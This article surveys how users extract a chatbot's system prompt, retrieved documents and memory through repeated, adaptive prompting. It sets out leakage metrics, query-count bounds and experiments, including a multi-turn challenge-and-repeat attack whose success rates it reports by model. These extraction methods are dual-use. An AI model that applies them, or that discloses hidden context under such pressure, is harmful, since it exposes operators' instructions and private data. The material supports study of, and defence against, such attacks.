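# Disclosure of a chatbot's hidden context through repeated prompting

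## What a chatbot's hidden context contains and how disclosure is measured

Hidden-context disclosure is the release, in a chatbot's answers, of text that its operator gives the language model but does not show the user. A language model produces text by predicting it piece by piece from the text before it. Companies that build chatbots on such models usually add instructions, reference material and records of earlier conversations to the user's question, and the model uses all of this text to answer. A user who asks repeatedly, choosing each question based on earlier answers (adaptive querying), can often learn more of the added text than any one answer reveals. Early research dealt mostly with the developer's instructions, but the subject now covers everything an application gives the model. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* notes that the security body OWASP broadened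 its scope in the same way in its 2026 list of risks.

### How an application fills the context window

The context window is all the text a language model can read when it produces an answer. The hidden context is everything in that window except the questions and answers the user has already written or seen. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists the window's usual contents as system instructions, conversation history, user messages, retrieved content and tool outputs. SecureFlag also includes tool descriptions.

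Suppose a pharmacy runs a support chatbot on its website, and a customer asks why a parcel is late. The application starts the context window with the system prompt, which is 400 words of developer's instructions on the chatbot's role, its tone, the subjects it should decline and the cases it should pass to staff. It then adds descriptions of the tools the model can call, such as a function that looks up an order by its number. Next, it searches its retrieval store, a collection of 2,000 passages from delivery terms, product leaflets and notes for staff, and copies the four passages that best match the question into the window. It may also add agent memory, which consists of saved records of earlier interactions, such as this customer's past request for evening deliveries. The earlier turns of the session follow, and the new question usually comes last. A turn is one user message and the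 chatbot's answer, and a session is the series of turns that the application attributes to one user and handles together.

In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted 150 system prompts into five levels, from simple personas of about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to commercial prompts of 4,000 tokens or more that combine a role, output formats, tool definitions, reasoning steps and safety rules. The pharmacy's prompt, at somewhat over 500 tokens, would fall in the middle.

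The application joins all these parts into one sequence of tokens, and the model reads that sequence from beginning to end as a single text. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the probability of an answer as

$$P(r \mid s, q) = \prod_{t} P(r_t \mid s, q, r_{1:t-1})$$

where *s* is the system prompt, *q* the user's query and *r* the answer; $r_t$ is the answer's token number *t*, and $r_{1:t-1}$ is the part of the answer already written. Each new token depends on everything to the right of the bar, and the developer's words stand there side by side with the user's. Retrieved passages and memories only make the list longer.

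Some models receive markers that show where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. For others, the application joins the two without markers, as Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) note in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*. The markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they separate. A model can use them to tell the two apart, and it can be trained to rank the developer's text above the user's, but it can still copy text from one side of a marker into its answer. According to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), attacks succeed because models do not always rank trusted instructions above untrusted input.

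### What a user can learn

A chatbot can disclose the text now in its context window, text that another question could bring into the window, or the rules that govern its answers. Research papers do not always distinguish between these, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

When the customer asks about the late parcel, the model's context window contains the 400-word system prompt and four passages, which the model can in principle repeat word for word.

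The other 1,996 passages are not in the context window, so the model cannot recite them. A different question would fetch different passages. The retrieval scope is everything in the retrieval store that some question from this user could bring into the window. If the pharmacy's application searches the whole store for every customer, the scope is all 2,000 passages. If it excludes 300 staff notes from customers' searches, the scope is 1,700, however a customer words the question. One answer can draw on at most four passages, so a customer cannot map the scope with a single question.

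A user can learn a rule without recovering any text. If a chatbot settles a £30 refund itself but passes a £60 one to staff, the customer learns that a limit lies between the two amounts. That limit may be in the system prompt or in ordinary program code that the model never reads. Conversely, an instruction that the chatbot recites accurately may have little effect on what it does.

Not all hidden context is secret. The pharmacy put its delivery terms in the store so that the chatbot would pass them on. The context boundary separates the hidden context that a chatbot discloses from the hidden context that it withholds. The pharmacy sets this boundary partly through its system prompt, which forbids the chatbot to tell customers that a particular medicine is running short.

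A customer asks how to store insulin at home, and the chatbot's answer mentions that the pharmacy keeps its own insulin with the refrigerated stock. The customer then asks where refrigerated products come from, and the chatbot replies that they all come from the northern depot. When the customer asks about delivery delays, the chatbot says the northern depot is sending nothing out until the 14th. Together these answers imply that no new insulin will reach the pharmacy before the 14th. No single answer states this or mentions a shortage, so a check that examines each answer separately finds nothing to block. The customer didn't need to plan the questions in advance, because each answer gave a reason to ask the next one.

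### The threat model

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a description of what an attacker can see and do. The usual attacker here is a remote user with "black-box" access, who can send questions and read answers but cannot see the model's internals or the hidden text. Zhang and colleagues describe a service that passes a secret prompt *p* and a query *q* to a model. The attacker sends queries *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, with *k* around 100, and works out a guess *g* from all the answers. Zhang and colleagues reset the service between queries, so only the attacker keeps a record of earlier answers.

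Nayan and colleagues give the attacker more freedom to ask many questions within one session, mix them with harmless ones, and revise the next question after an answer or a refusal. Earlier turns in the session are also in the context window, so the attacker's previous questions influence the next answer. Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who spread their questions over several accounts, which is a significant limitation for any defence that relies on watching sessions. For retrieval stores, *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) similarly assumes that the attacker does not know the documents, the retrieval method or the system prompt, and cannot plant documents in the store.

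The user may not see the model's full output. Li and colleagues give the example of agents, programs in which a model operates software for the user, who may see only the resulting clicks and entries. The user may also mean no harm. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) includes ordinary questions among its attacks, such as asking the chatbot to describe itself, because honest answers follow the system prompt closely enough for someone to reconstruct parts of it.

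Extraction is an attempt to obtain the hidden text, prompt injection an attempt to override the application's instructions, and jailbreaking an attempt to get past the model's behavioural or safety restrictions. Prompt injection or jailbreaking can help with extraction, but success at one of the three does not establish success at another, as Nayan and colleagues observe.

### Measures of copied text

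To score a disclosure, a researcher must compare the chatbot's output with the real hidden text, called the ground truth. In a controlled experiment, the researcher has this text because they chose the system prompt. A user of a deployed chatbot usually does not have it, and Zhang and colleagues warn that models can invent prompts as plausible as ones written by people.

The strictest score is exact match, which Das and colleagues define as 1 if the answer equals the system prompt and 0 otherwise. An answer that repeats the prompt perfectly after a one-line greeting therefore scores 0. Substring match is less strict and is 1 if the whole prompt appears anywhere in the answer. Zhang and colleagues use "exact-match" differently, requiring every sentence of the prompt to appear somewhere in the guess, in any order and with anything in between, so the answer with the greeting passes.

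All of these fail on a changed comma or capital letter unless the researcher first smooths such differences out. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely mainly on ROUGE-L recall:

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall}(p, g) = \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(\mathrm{tokens}(p), \mathrm{tokens}(g))|}{|\mathrm{tokens}(p)|}$$

The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts is the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and Zhang and colleagues interpret it as the fraction of the prompt that leaked. They count a prompt as extracted if the score is at least 0.9, a threshold that later studies adopted.

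Suppose the pharmacy's system prompt contains the rule "Refer any refund request above forty pounds to the duty pharmacist first". The rule has twelve words, and for simplicity each counts as one token. One customer gets the answer "The pharmacist on duty has to see every claim for money back over forty pounds". The longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the rule has two words ("forty pounds", for instance), which gives 2/12. Another customer gets the rule verbatim, except that the model has written "ninety" instead of "forty".

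| Measure | Reworded, limit correct | Near-verbatim, limit wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Substring match | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Leak at the 0.9 threshold | no | yes |
| Customer knows the real limit | yes | no |

The ranking is backwards for anyone who cares about the refund limit. Li and colleagues give a similar case, in which the target sentence tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. A version that tells the agent to refuse each of these steps scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L because it keeps nearly all the wording, while a structured paraphrase that preserves the task scores 27. BERTScore, which compares words by their numerical representations and should in theory capture meaning better, also scores the reversed version higher, by about 97 to 87.

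When an answer is compared with the whole 400-word prompt, a score of 0.9 requires 360 words in the right order. An answer can therefore omit the 12-word refund rule and 28 other words and still count as a leak. An answer that contains only the refund rule, word for word, scores 12/400, or 0.03, and doesn't count as a leak. The formula also doesn't penalise extra text, which can lengthen the common subsequence but never shorten it.

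Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, reduced the length problem by scoring the parts separately, labelling each answer as leaking the task instructions, the retrieved documents, both or neither. They also compared ROUGE-L recall with the judgement of human annotators on a small sample. At the 0.9 threshold, ROUGE-L caught every leak the annotators had marked. Its precision on answers to the opening attack was only 0.64, however, so the annotators saw no leak in roughly one in three of the answers it flagged. A GPT-4 judge had the same precision on those answers and missed about a fifth of the leaks. On answers to the follow-up attack, precision rose to 0.96 for ROUGE-L and 0.87 for the judge. The simpler measure therefore did better in this comparison, though the sample is too small to settle much.

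Li and colleagues propose three other tests. The first checks for keywords that carry the prompt's structure, such as names of operations and constraints. The second runs a system on the recovered prompt and checks whether it behaves like the original system. The third measures how much the recovered prompt raises the success of a later attack. The last two are closer to the harm that a developer fears, but they don't measure how much text came out.

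### Measures of meaning

*The Model's Tell* (2026) distinguishes verbatim leakage, where the model reveals the exact contents, from semantic leakage, where it gives the same information in other words. Researchers measure semantic leakage by having another language model judge the answer or by computing semantic similarity. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) uses both methods, and its judge grades each answer from 1 to 10. The judge in *PSM* (2025) gives only a yes or no on whether the answer conveys the full meaning of the original prompt.

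Semantic similarity starts from an encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts close in meaning tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(p, g) = \frac{\mathbf{e}_p \cdot \mathbf{e}_g}{\|\mathbf{e}_p\| \, \|\mathbf{e}_g\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It does not count words or facts, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that the chatbot disclosed 60% of its prompt.

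A high similarity score between a chatbot's reply and its hidden context may not mean that the reply disclosed anything. Many encoders crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, which makes any two texts look alike. *SimCSE* (2021) set out to reduce this problem with a different training method. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports similarities of 0.4 to 0.7 between unrelated texts for one common family of encoders. The score for unrelated text also varies by encoder. When *Benchmarking LLM powered Chatbots* (2023) compared reference answers with random words, one encoder gave a similarity of about 0.5 and another gave 0.

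System prompts also share a genre, and often a subject, so two different ones can score high on similarity. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), a study of machine-written stories, paired each of its story prompts with the most similar other prompt in the collection and found a mean similarity of 0.668. A guess that scores 0.6 against the pharmacy's system prompt could easily be another shop's system prompt.

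Jiang and colleagues measured the floor for prompt extraction, meaning the score an attack gets when nothing leaks. They ran their attacks on a model with no system prompt and scored the results against the prompts it would otherwise have had. On a scale from −100 to 100, similarity for the Llama model they tested still averaged 73 for hostile questions and 83 for ordinary ones. BLEU, a measure of shared short phrases, was 0.3 and 1.9 out of 100 in the same runs. The floor is probably higher for ordinary questions because the reconstruction method writes something that looks like a system prompt whatever it receives. With the real prompts in place and no defence, both similarity scores were about 91, only eight points above the floor for ordinary questions.

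A similarity score should therefore be reported with its floor, the score that unrelated prompts get from the same encoder on the same kind of text. For example, Das and colleagues count an extraction as successful when the cosine similarity reaches 0.9. That threshold is demanding if unrelated prompts score 0.2, but much weaker if they score 0.83.

### Success rates and coverage

Studies turn scores for individual answers into an attack success rate by calculating the share of extraction attempts that meet their own definition of leakage. These definitions differ as much as the metrics do. *PSM* counts a prompt as leaked if ROUGE-L recall reaches 0.9 or the judge finds a paraphrase. Agarwal and colleagues count an answer as a full success even if it leaks only the documents or only the instructions.

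The measured disclosure rate depends just as much on what counts as an attempt. Zhang and colleagues send up to 105 queries per system prompt, choose the most credible result as their guess, and report the share of prompts they guessed correctly. Agarwal and colleagues report the share of individual leakage attempts that worked. If 20 chatbots each receive 100 questions and each reveals its prompt in exactly one answer, the rate per question is 1%. The rate per chatbot is 100% if the attacker can tell which answer is the real one. Both figures are correct, but the rate per chatbot is more relevant for a user who can ask as often as he likes.

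Retrieval stores and agent memories need a different measure because no single answer could contain them. Coverage is the share of a store or memory recovered after a given number of queries. At four passages per question, 100 questions can recover at most 400 of the pharmacy's 2,000 passages, or 20% coverage, and full coverage takes at least 500 questions. Actual coverage will be lower if questions retrieve the same passages more than once or the model omits part of a passage from its answer. Coverage also depends on which text measure the researcher uses to decide whether a passage has been recovered, and any flaws in that measure affect the result. It depends, too, on whether the researcher divides by the whole store or only by the part within the user's retrieval scope.

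Coverage gives every passage the same weight. The customer who worked out that no insulin would arrive before the 14th needed perhaps three passages, or 0.15% of the store. Exact match, ROUGE-L recall and semantic similarity would measure this disclosure no better, because no text in the pharmacy's hidden context states that conclusion.

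## Theory: how much repeated answers can reveal

The customer who worked out the insulin shortage needed three answers, but copying the pharmacy's whole retrieval store would take at least 500. Four simple models help explain such differences by estimating how many answers it takes to identify a secret, how much repeated attempts raise the chance of a leak, how quickly questions reveal a store's contents, and how fast a formal privacy guarantee weakens. Each model makes an assumption that often doesn't hold for real chatbots.

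### Information per answer

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A secret *T* with *K* equally likely values has an uncertainty, or entropy, of $H(T) = \log_2 K$ bits. The mutual information between the secret and an answer *Z* is the average amount by which the answer reduces that uncertainty:

$$I(Z;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid Z)$$

Suppose the pharmacy's refund limit could be any whole number of pounds from £1 to £1,024, and a customer considers all of them equally likely. Identifying the limit then takes $H(T) = 10$ bits of information. If each answer adds at most ℓ bits on average to what the earlier answers revealed, the customer needs at least $H(T)/\ell$ answers. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) derives this bound for chatbots with access to company documents. For the refund limit, it gives a minimum of 10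 answers at 1 bit each, or 100 at 0.1 bit each.

How close a customer gets to this minimum depends on which questions they ask. Learning whether the chatbot would settle a £513 refund on its own rules out half of the possible limits. If the customer uses adaptive querying, choosing each later question to halve what remains, they find the exact limit after ten answers in total. If they choose all ten amounts in advance, they can only narrow the limit to one of 11 intervals, which are about £93 wide on average.

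Prior knowledge shortens the search. If the customer thinks there is a 50% chance that the limit is £50, and spreads the other 50% evenly over the other amounts, the uncertainty falls from 10 bits to about 6.

The cap on information per answer is the weakest assumption, because a chatbot's answers are long. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 15.6 bits, so an answer of 100 tokens can carry more than 1,500 bits. If one answer quotes the refund rule verbatim, it reveals all 10 bits and no further prompts are needed.

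A refusal can also reveal information. Suppose the chatbot refuses a question under 256 of the 1,024 possible limits and answers it under the rest. A refusal then gives the customer 2 bits and an answer gives 0.4, for an average of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues showed that refusals can reveal a limit, using a system prompt that capped email drafts at 100 words and a filter that withheld any answer that seemed to leak the prompt. They had the model state different word limits between 20 and 200. The filter blocked only the statements with limits close to 100, so the blocked answers revealed the number.

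Any system prompt that changes a chatbot's answers leaks some information through them. Jiang and colleagues also point out that the only way to reduce the mutual information to zero is to withhold the system prompt from the model, which then cannot follow it.

### Experiments on the information bound

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, allow for an attacker who accepts some chance of error, η. They argue that the number of queries must be at least

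$$N \geq \frac{\log_2(1/\eta)}{I(Z;T)}$$

This can't be right for every secret. One truthful yes or no settles a yes/no question with no error at all, but the formula demands seven queries for an error rate of 1%. For secrets with many possible values, Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a safer version from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links error to remaining uncertainty:

$$N \geq \frac{(1-\eta)\log_2 K - 1}{I(Z;T)}$$

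With 1,024 possible limits and a 5% error rate, the customer needs at least 9 answers if each reveals 1 bit, or 85 if each reveals 0.1 bit. Accepting some error therefore reduces the minimum number of answers only slightly.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the predicted relation between leakage and effort by attacking seven language models, with system-prompt extraction as one of three tasks. The attacker saw either the answer alone, the answer with the model's visible reasoning, the answer with token probabilities (the model's scores for possible next tokens), or all of these. They estimated how much information each query leaked and counted the queries needed for success, up to 2,000. If effort is inversely proportional to leakage, a plot of the two on logarithmic scales should have a slope of −1. The average slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97 for adaptive attacks, and between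 −0.32 and 0.26 for attacks that only paraphrased a fixed set of requests.

Across the tasks, attackers who saw only answers needed about a thousand queries. Seeing token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and seeing the model's reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

These results support the inverse relation, but they don't show how much of a prompt each answer gives away. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated how much information the output carried about whether the attack had succeeded, which can't exceed 1 bit because success is a yes/no label. Their adaptive attacks also used different search methods from the fixed ones, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. *Spore* (2026) applies the same framework to extracting private data from GPT-5.4 and reports more than 1 bit per query. It bases its reference ceiling of 1.5 bits on empirical observations, but the theory allows a long answer to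 reveal far more.

### Inferring a prompt from ordinary answers

A chatbot can reveal much of what its system prompt means without quoting any of it. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained a model, output2prompt, to reconstruct a hidden prompt from a chatbot's answers. For system prompts, they collected 64 short answers to ordinary questions about each chatbot. An encoder converted each answer into numbers separately, and a decoder used all the numbers to guess the prompt. The training data was 25,000 known prompts, each paired with its answers.

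The guesses usually captured the subject but seldom the wording. In a separate test on hidden user prompts given to Llama 2 Chat, the average semantic similarity was 96.7 out of 100, but only 21% of guesses matched exactly. On real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, a marketplace for customised chatbots, semantic similarity was 89.9, but BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, was only 6.4 out of 100.

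The similarity score for real prompts is only about seven points above the floor of 83. Jiang and colleagues measured that floor for output2prompt on prompts from the same store, but with a different target model. A GPT-4o judge provides better evidence. It rated 65.5% of the guesses as likely to produce outputs similar to those of the original prompts, though Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov describe these judgements as noisy.

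More answers helped only up to a point. In the test on user prompts, increasing the number of answers from 64 to 256 raised BLEU from 56.8 to 57.7, while similarity fell slightly. This may be because an answer adds almost no new information when it repeats what earlier answers implied. The limits of the trained model may also play a part.

Some instructions leave no trace in ordinary answers. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of a prompt that switches the chatbot to a second role when the user enters a keyword. Without the keyword, their method would recover only the first role. The pharmacy's rule against mentioning shortages would also stay hidden until a customer asked about something in short supply. Length is another obstacle. For system prompts that averaged 433 tokens, the guesses averaged 204, so they must have left out or condensed a good deal, although similarity was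 still 97.4.

No number of answers can distinguish two system prompts that lead to the same distribution of answers to every question. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, note that one prompt can produce many responses and many prompts can produce similar ones. This limit matters little to a competitor who wants to copy the chatbot's behaviour, because either prompt will do.

Later methods extract more information from each output. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, combine the numerical representations of several outputs from the same prompt. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use token probabilities from several steps of an answer. Their method exactly recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts as earlier methods, in one case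 raising the rate from 17% to 60%.

Recovering a long prompt exactly remains much harder. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) reports that no existing method reliably recovers the input from output text or token scores alone. The paper's own method, which requires access to the model's internals, reconstructed natural text of up to 17 tokens, while the pharmacy's system prompt has more than 500.

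### Repeated attempts

A user who wants the exact text can simply keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.05, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds. It takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

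Repeated attempts against one chatbot are seldom independent, because they all face the same model, system prompt and filters. Whatever blocked the first attempt will often block the next. If the application always selects the model's most probable token, asking an identical question in a fresh session will normally produce an identical answer, so 20 tries will reveal no more than one. In controlled experiments on hidden instructions, repeating a plain request did not help.

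Differences between chatbots similarly make the average success rate over repeated attempts lower than the formula predicts from the average *p*. Suppose half of all chatbots leak in 10% of attempts and the other half never leak. The average rate per attempt is 5%, as before, but after 20 attempts only 44% of the chatbots have leaked, and that share can never exceed 50%. Any variation in *p* between chatbots has this effect because $(1-p)^n$ is a convex function of *p*.

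*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports this pattern for mathematics problems and for requests designed to elicit harmful answers. On any one problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all problems, success usually improved much more slowly, following a power law, because a few problems had success rates very close to zero. The study did not test prompt extraction, but the arithmetic applies to any set of targets that differ in difficulty.

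Dependence between attempts can also help the user. Within one session, a refusal stays in the context window and may make another refusal more likely, but a partial answer may suggest a better question. The chance of success can therefore rise as the user adapts, and a formula based on the first attempt's *p* would then underestimate the risk.

### Coverage of a retrieval store

A retrieval store presents a different problem, because each success reveals only a few passages. Suppose that each query fetches *k* of the store's *N* passages at random and that the chatbot discloses them in full. A given passage escapes one query with probability $1 - k/N$ and escapes *n* independent queries with probability $(1-k/N)^n$. The expected coverage is therefore

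$$C(n) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^n$$

For the pharmacy, with 2,000 passages and four per query, this gives 63% after 500 queries and 86% after 1,000. The second 500 queries add much less than the first because more of the passages they retrieve are ones the user already has.

The last few passages take the longest to find. Collecting them all is a version of the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys random coupons until the set is complete. *Asymptotic Results for Uniform Group Drawing in the Coupon Collector's Problem* (2026) shows that when coupons come in groups of fixed size $k$, the expected number of groups needed to collect all $N$ coupons is close to $(N/k)\,H_N$, where $H_N = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N$. For the pharmacy, that is about 4,090 queries, of which the last passage takes 500 on average.

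Restricting the retrieval scope changes how much of the store repeated queries can cover. If the application excludes 300 staff notes from customers' searches, 500 random queries cover 69% of the remaining 1,700 passages, or 59% of the whole store.

A real application retrieves the passages that best match the question, not a random selection, so passages on common subjects appear often and others hardly ever. If a query fetches passage *i* with probability $q_i$, expected coverage becomes the average of $1-(1-q_i)^n$ over all passages. *A note on the coupon-collector's problem with multiple arrivals and the random sampling* (2012) covers the corresponding problem of completing a collection when some coupons are rarer than others.

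Suppose that 200 popular passages fill half of the places in the pharmacy's search results, and the other 1,800 share the rest. The table compares this uneven retrieval with random retrieval and with the best possible case, in which every query fetches only new passages.

| Queries | Random retrieval | Uneven retrieval | No repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 16% | 20% |
| 500 | 63% | 48% | 100% |
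| 1,000 | 86% | 70% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 90% | 100% |

How often a document is retrieved depends on the questions as well as the document store. In *Private-RAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted how often documents recurred among the top 50 search results for sets of test questions. Most of the retrieved documents appeared for only one or two questions when the questions were unrelated, but many appeared repeatedly when the questions formed chains about the same people or things.

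A user who keeps asking about one subject will cover less than the random formula predicts. A user who steers towards subjects not yet seen can cover more, up to the no-repeats limit. The formula is a useful reference point for measured coverage curves, but not a lower or upper bound.

### Differential privacy and the cost of many answers

Differential privacy limits what a system's outputs can reveal about any one record in its data. It does so by adding randomness to the computation, so that the outputs would be almost as likely if the record were missing. Let *D* and *D′* be two versions of a retrieval store that differ in one document. A randomised mechanism *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

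$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including a particular document makes any answer at most about 1.105 times as likely. Many systems use a weaker version that adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side.

The guarantee weakens with every answer. Under the basic composition rule, the values of ε add up, even if the user chooses each question after reading the earlier answers. Fifty answers at 0.1 each give a bound of

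$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} \leq 50 \times 0.1 = 5$$

At ε = 5, the document can make a whole series of answers up to 148 times as likely as it would be without the document. If someone tries to tell from the answers whether the document is in the store, the gap between their rate of correct detections and their rate of false alarms can be at most 5 percentage points after one answer, but almost 99 points after fifty. The guarantee therefore rules out little after fifty answers, although the summed ε is an upper bound and the actual leakage may be far smaller, especially if most questions have nothing to do with the document.

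More careful accounting helps only when ε is small. Zhang (2026) calculates in *From One Query to Many* that for 100 answers at ε = 1, the best general method lowers the total ε from 100 to about 83.5 if one accepts a δ of one in a million. At ε = 3 or more per answer, the saving almost disappears. This is a problem for chatbots that search private documents, because several published systems need values of about 5 to 10 to give useful answers. Wu and colleagues found that 100 answers protected one by one were reasonably useful only when the total ε was above 1,000.

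Two methods can stop the total privacy loss from growing with every question. The application can give each document its own privacy budget, draw on it only when a question brings that document into consideration, and stop using the document when the budget runs out. Alternatively, the operator can use differential privacy once to create a synthetic version of the store and answer every question from that. Later answers then add no privacy loss, as long as the application never goes back to the original documents. Both methods can reduce answer quality, and tests of private retrieval have measured this reduction.

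Even a small total ε protects a pharmacy customer less than they might expect, because the guarantee usually applies to one document and a customer may have many. In Zhang's example, a patient has 20 records in a store protected at ε = 10, so the general bound for that patient weakens to ε = 200. If the pharmacy held 20 records about one customer, fifty answers at ε = 0.1 each would give a bound of 5 for each record and 100 for the customer.

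The guarantee for answers also fails if the chatbot shows its sources, because displaying a document word for word reveals with certainty that the store contains it, which no value of ε permits. The guarantee does not cover search logs or response times unless the analysis includes them.

Facts that appear in many documents receive little protection. If ten passages mention that the northern depot is closed until the 14th, removing one would hardly change the chatbot's answers. The chatbot can therefore disclose the closure without violating the guarantee for any single passage, and the customer could work out from it that no insulin was coming.

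Differentially private training limits what a model reveals about its training data, but the model can still repeat whatever the application puts in its context window. A guarantee for the retrieval store does not cover the system prompt either. An operator could in principle treat the whole prompt as the protected record, but at ε = 0.1 the chatbot would have to answer almost as it would under any other prompt, so the pharmacy's instructions would have almost no effect.

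## Controlled experiments on hidden instructions

Whether repeated prompting works depends on how a chatbot's later answers relate to its earlier ones. Researchers can't determine this from theory alone, but they can test it by writing the hidden text themselves and changing one feature of the attack at a time. Such experiments on system prompts have covered models from the chatbots of early 2024 to those released in September 2026.

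### A second request in the same session

In March 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested ten models as question-answering assistants. Seven were commercial, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro, and three were open models that anyone can download. The context window held a fixed set of task instructions and the two documents that best matched the user's question, about 200 words in all. The documents covered news, finance, law and medicine. For each domain, GPT-4 wrote 200 questions, one per document.

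The user's first message asked one of these questions and also told the chatbot to reveal the text in its context window. A second message in the same session claimed that the chatbot had not followed instructions and repeated the request. Agarwal and colleagues expected this to work because of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give way when a user objects to an answer.

On average, the opening message succeeded in 17.7% of cases and the follow-up in 86.2%. For GPT-4, success rose from 1.6% to 99.9%. The published averages exclude one model, Claude 1.3, and including it raises them to 18.6% and 87.6%.

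The real increase in leakage was probably steeper, because the ROUGE-L test raised more false alarms on opening answers than on follow-up answers. Correcting for this gives leakage rates of very roughly 11% for opening answers and 83% for follow-up answers. A detector that misses nothing and raises false alarms overstates leakage, although Agarwal and colleagues say the low precision makes their figures an underestimate.

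The system prompt in these runs did not ask for secrecy. Agarwal and colleagues added that instruction only later, as a defence. GPT-4's 99.9% result therefore reflects how readily it disclosed text it had not been told to protect.

Follow-up leaks usually exposed everything at once. The table divides the answers by what they disclosed.

| Disclosed | Commercial, opening | Commercial, follow-up | Open, opening | Open, follow-up |
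|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and documents | 5.3% | 67.9% | 2.6% | 63.5% |
| Documents only | 8.1% | 5.3% | 13.2% | 16.8% |
| Instructions only | 5.1% | 11.4% | 3.0% | 14.0% |
| Neither | 81.5% | 15.3% | 81.2% | 5.7% |

After the first message, both groups of models disclosed documents more often than instructions. After the follow-up, the commercial models were slightly more likely to disclose their instructions (79%) than their documents (73%). The same request usually led to the disclosure of both, so a developer who considers the system prompt harmless but the retrieved passages private has little reason to feel reassured.

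Leak rates varied widely by subject for some models. Gemini Pro's leak rate after the follow-up message ranged from 96.5% on news to 3% on medicine. Its rate on medicine had been 29% after the opening message. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that a content filter in Google's service blocked the medical requests. If so, Gemini's average reflects both the model and the filter.

### Repeating a request and challenging an answer

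The follow-up message challenged the chatbot's previous answer and repeated the request. Agarwal and colleagues ran four versions of the session on a smaller set of questions to separate the effects of the two. The table shows each version's success at the second message.

| Opening message | Second message | Average | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Challenge | 20% | 0.5% | 55.5% | 34.5% |
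| Ordinary question | Challenge and request | 57.5% | 46% | 21.5% | 42% |
| Question and request | Request | 47.2% | 22.5% | 78% | 53% |
| Question and request | Challenge and request | 86.5% | 100% | 71% | 43% |

When the user made the request twice without a challenge, the success rate rose from 17.3% on the first message to 47.2% on the second. If the two attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the second rate would also have been 17.3%.

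Some of the 30-point rise may come from the second message being simpler, rather than from repetition. The opening message combined the request with an ordinary question, and when an attack failed, the model had often just answered the question. The second message did not include such a question. Agarwal and colleagues did not try sending the request alone at the start, which would have helped separate the two effects.

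The effect of the challenge is easier to isolate because the opening message was of the same kind with and without it. Adding the challenge raised the average success rate from 47.2% to 86.5%, and GPT-4's from 22.5% to 100%. The challenge worked better when the user really had made an earlier request; after an ordinary question, the same combination of challenge and request succeeded 57.5% of the time.

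However, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro both leaked less when the user added a challenge to the repeated request. Claude 2.1 leaked most when the user simply asked twice. An attacker who didn't know which model a chatbot used would have had to find out by trying which approach worked better, and a two-message session is too short for that.

### From fixed requests to adaptive attackers

Early attackers chose their requests before seeing any of the target's answers. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Perez and Ribeiro built a framework in 2022 for studying how GPT-3 leaks its instructions. In 2023, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito used a fixed list of queries.

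Later projects automated the writing of requests or collected requests systematically. PLeak (2024) used a stand-in model under the attacker's control to compute effective requests, which the attacker then sent to the target. Raccoon (2024) collected handwritten requests into a benchmark. LeakAgent (2025) trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LeakAgent's training set contained only 87 prompts. The attacker in *Just Ask* adapts to each target during the attack.

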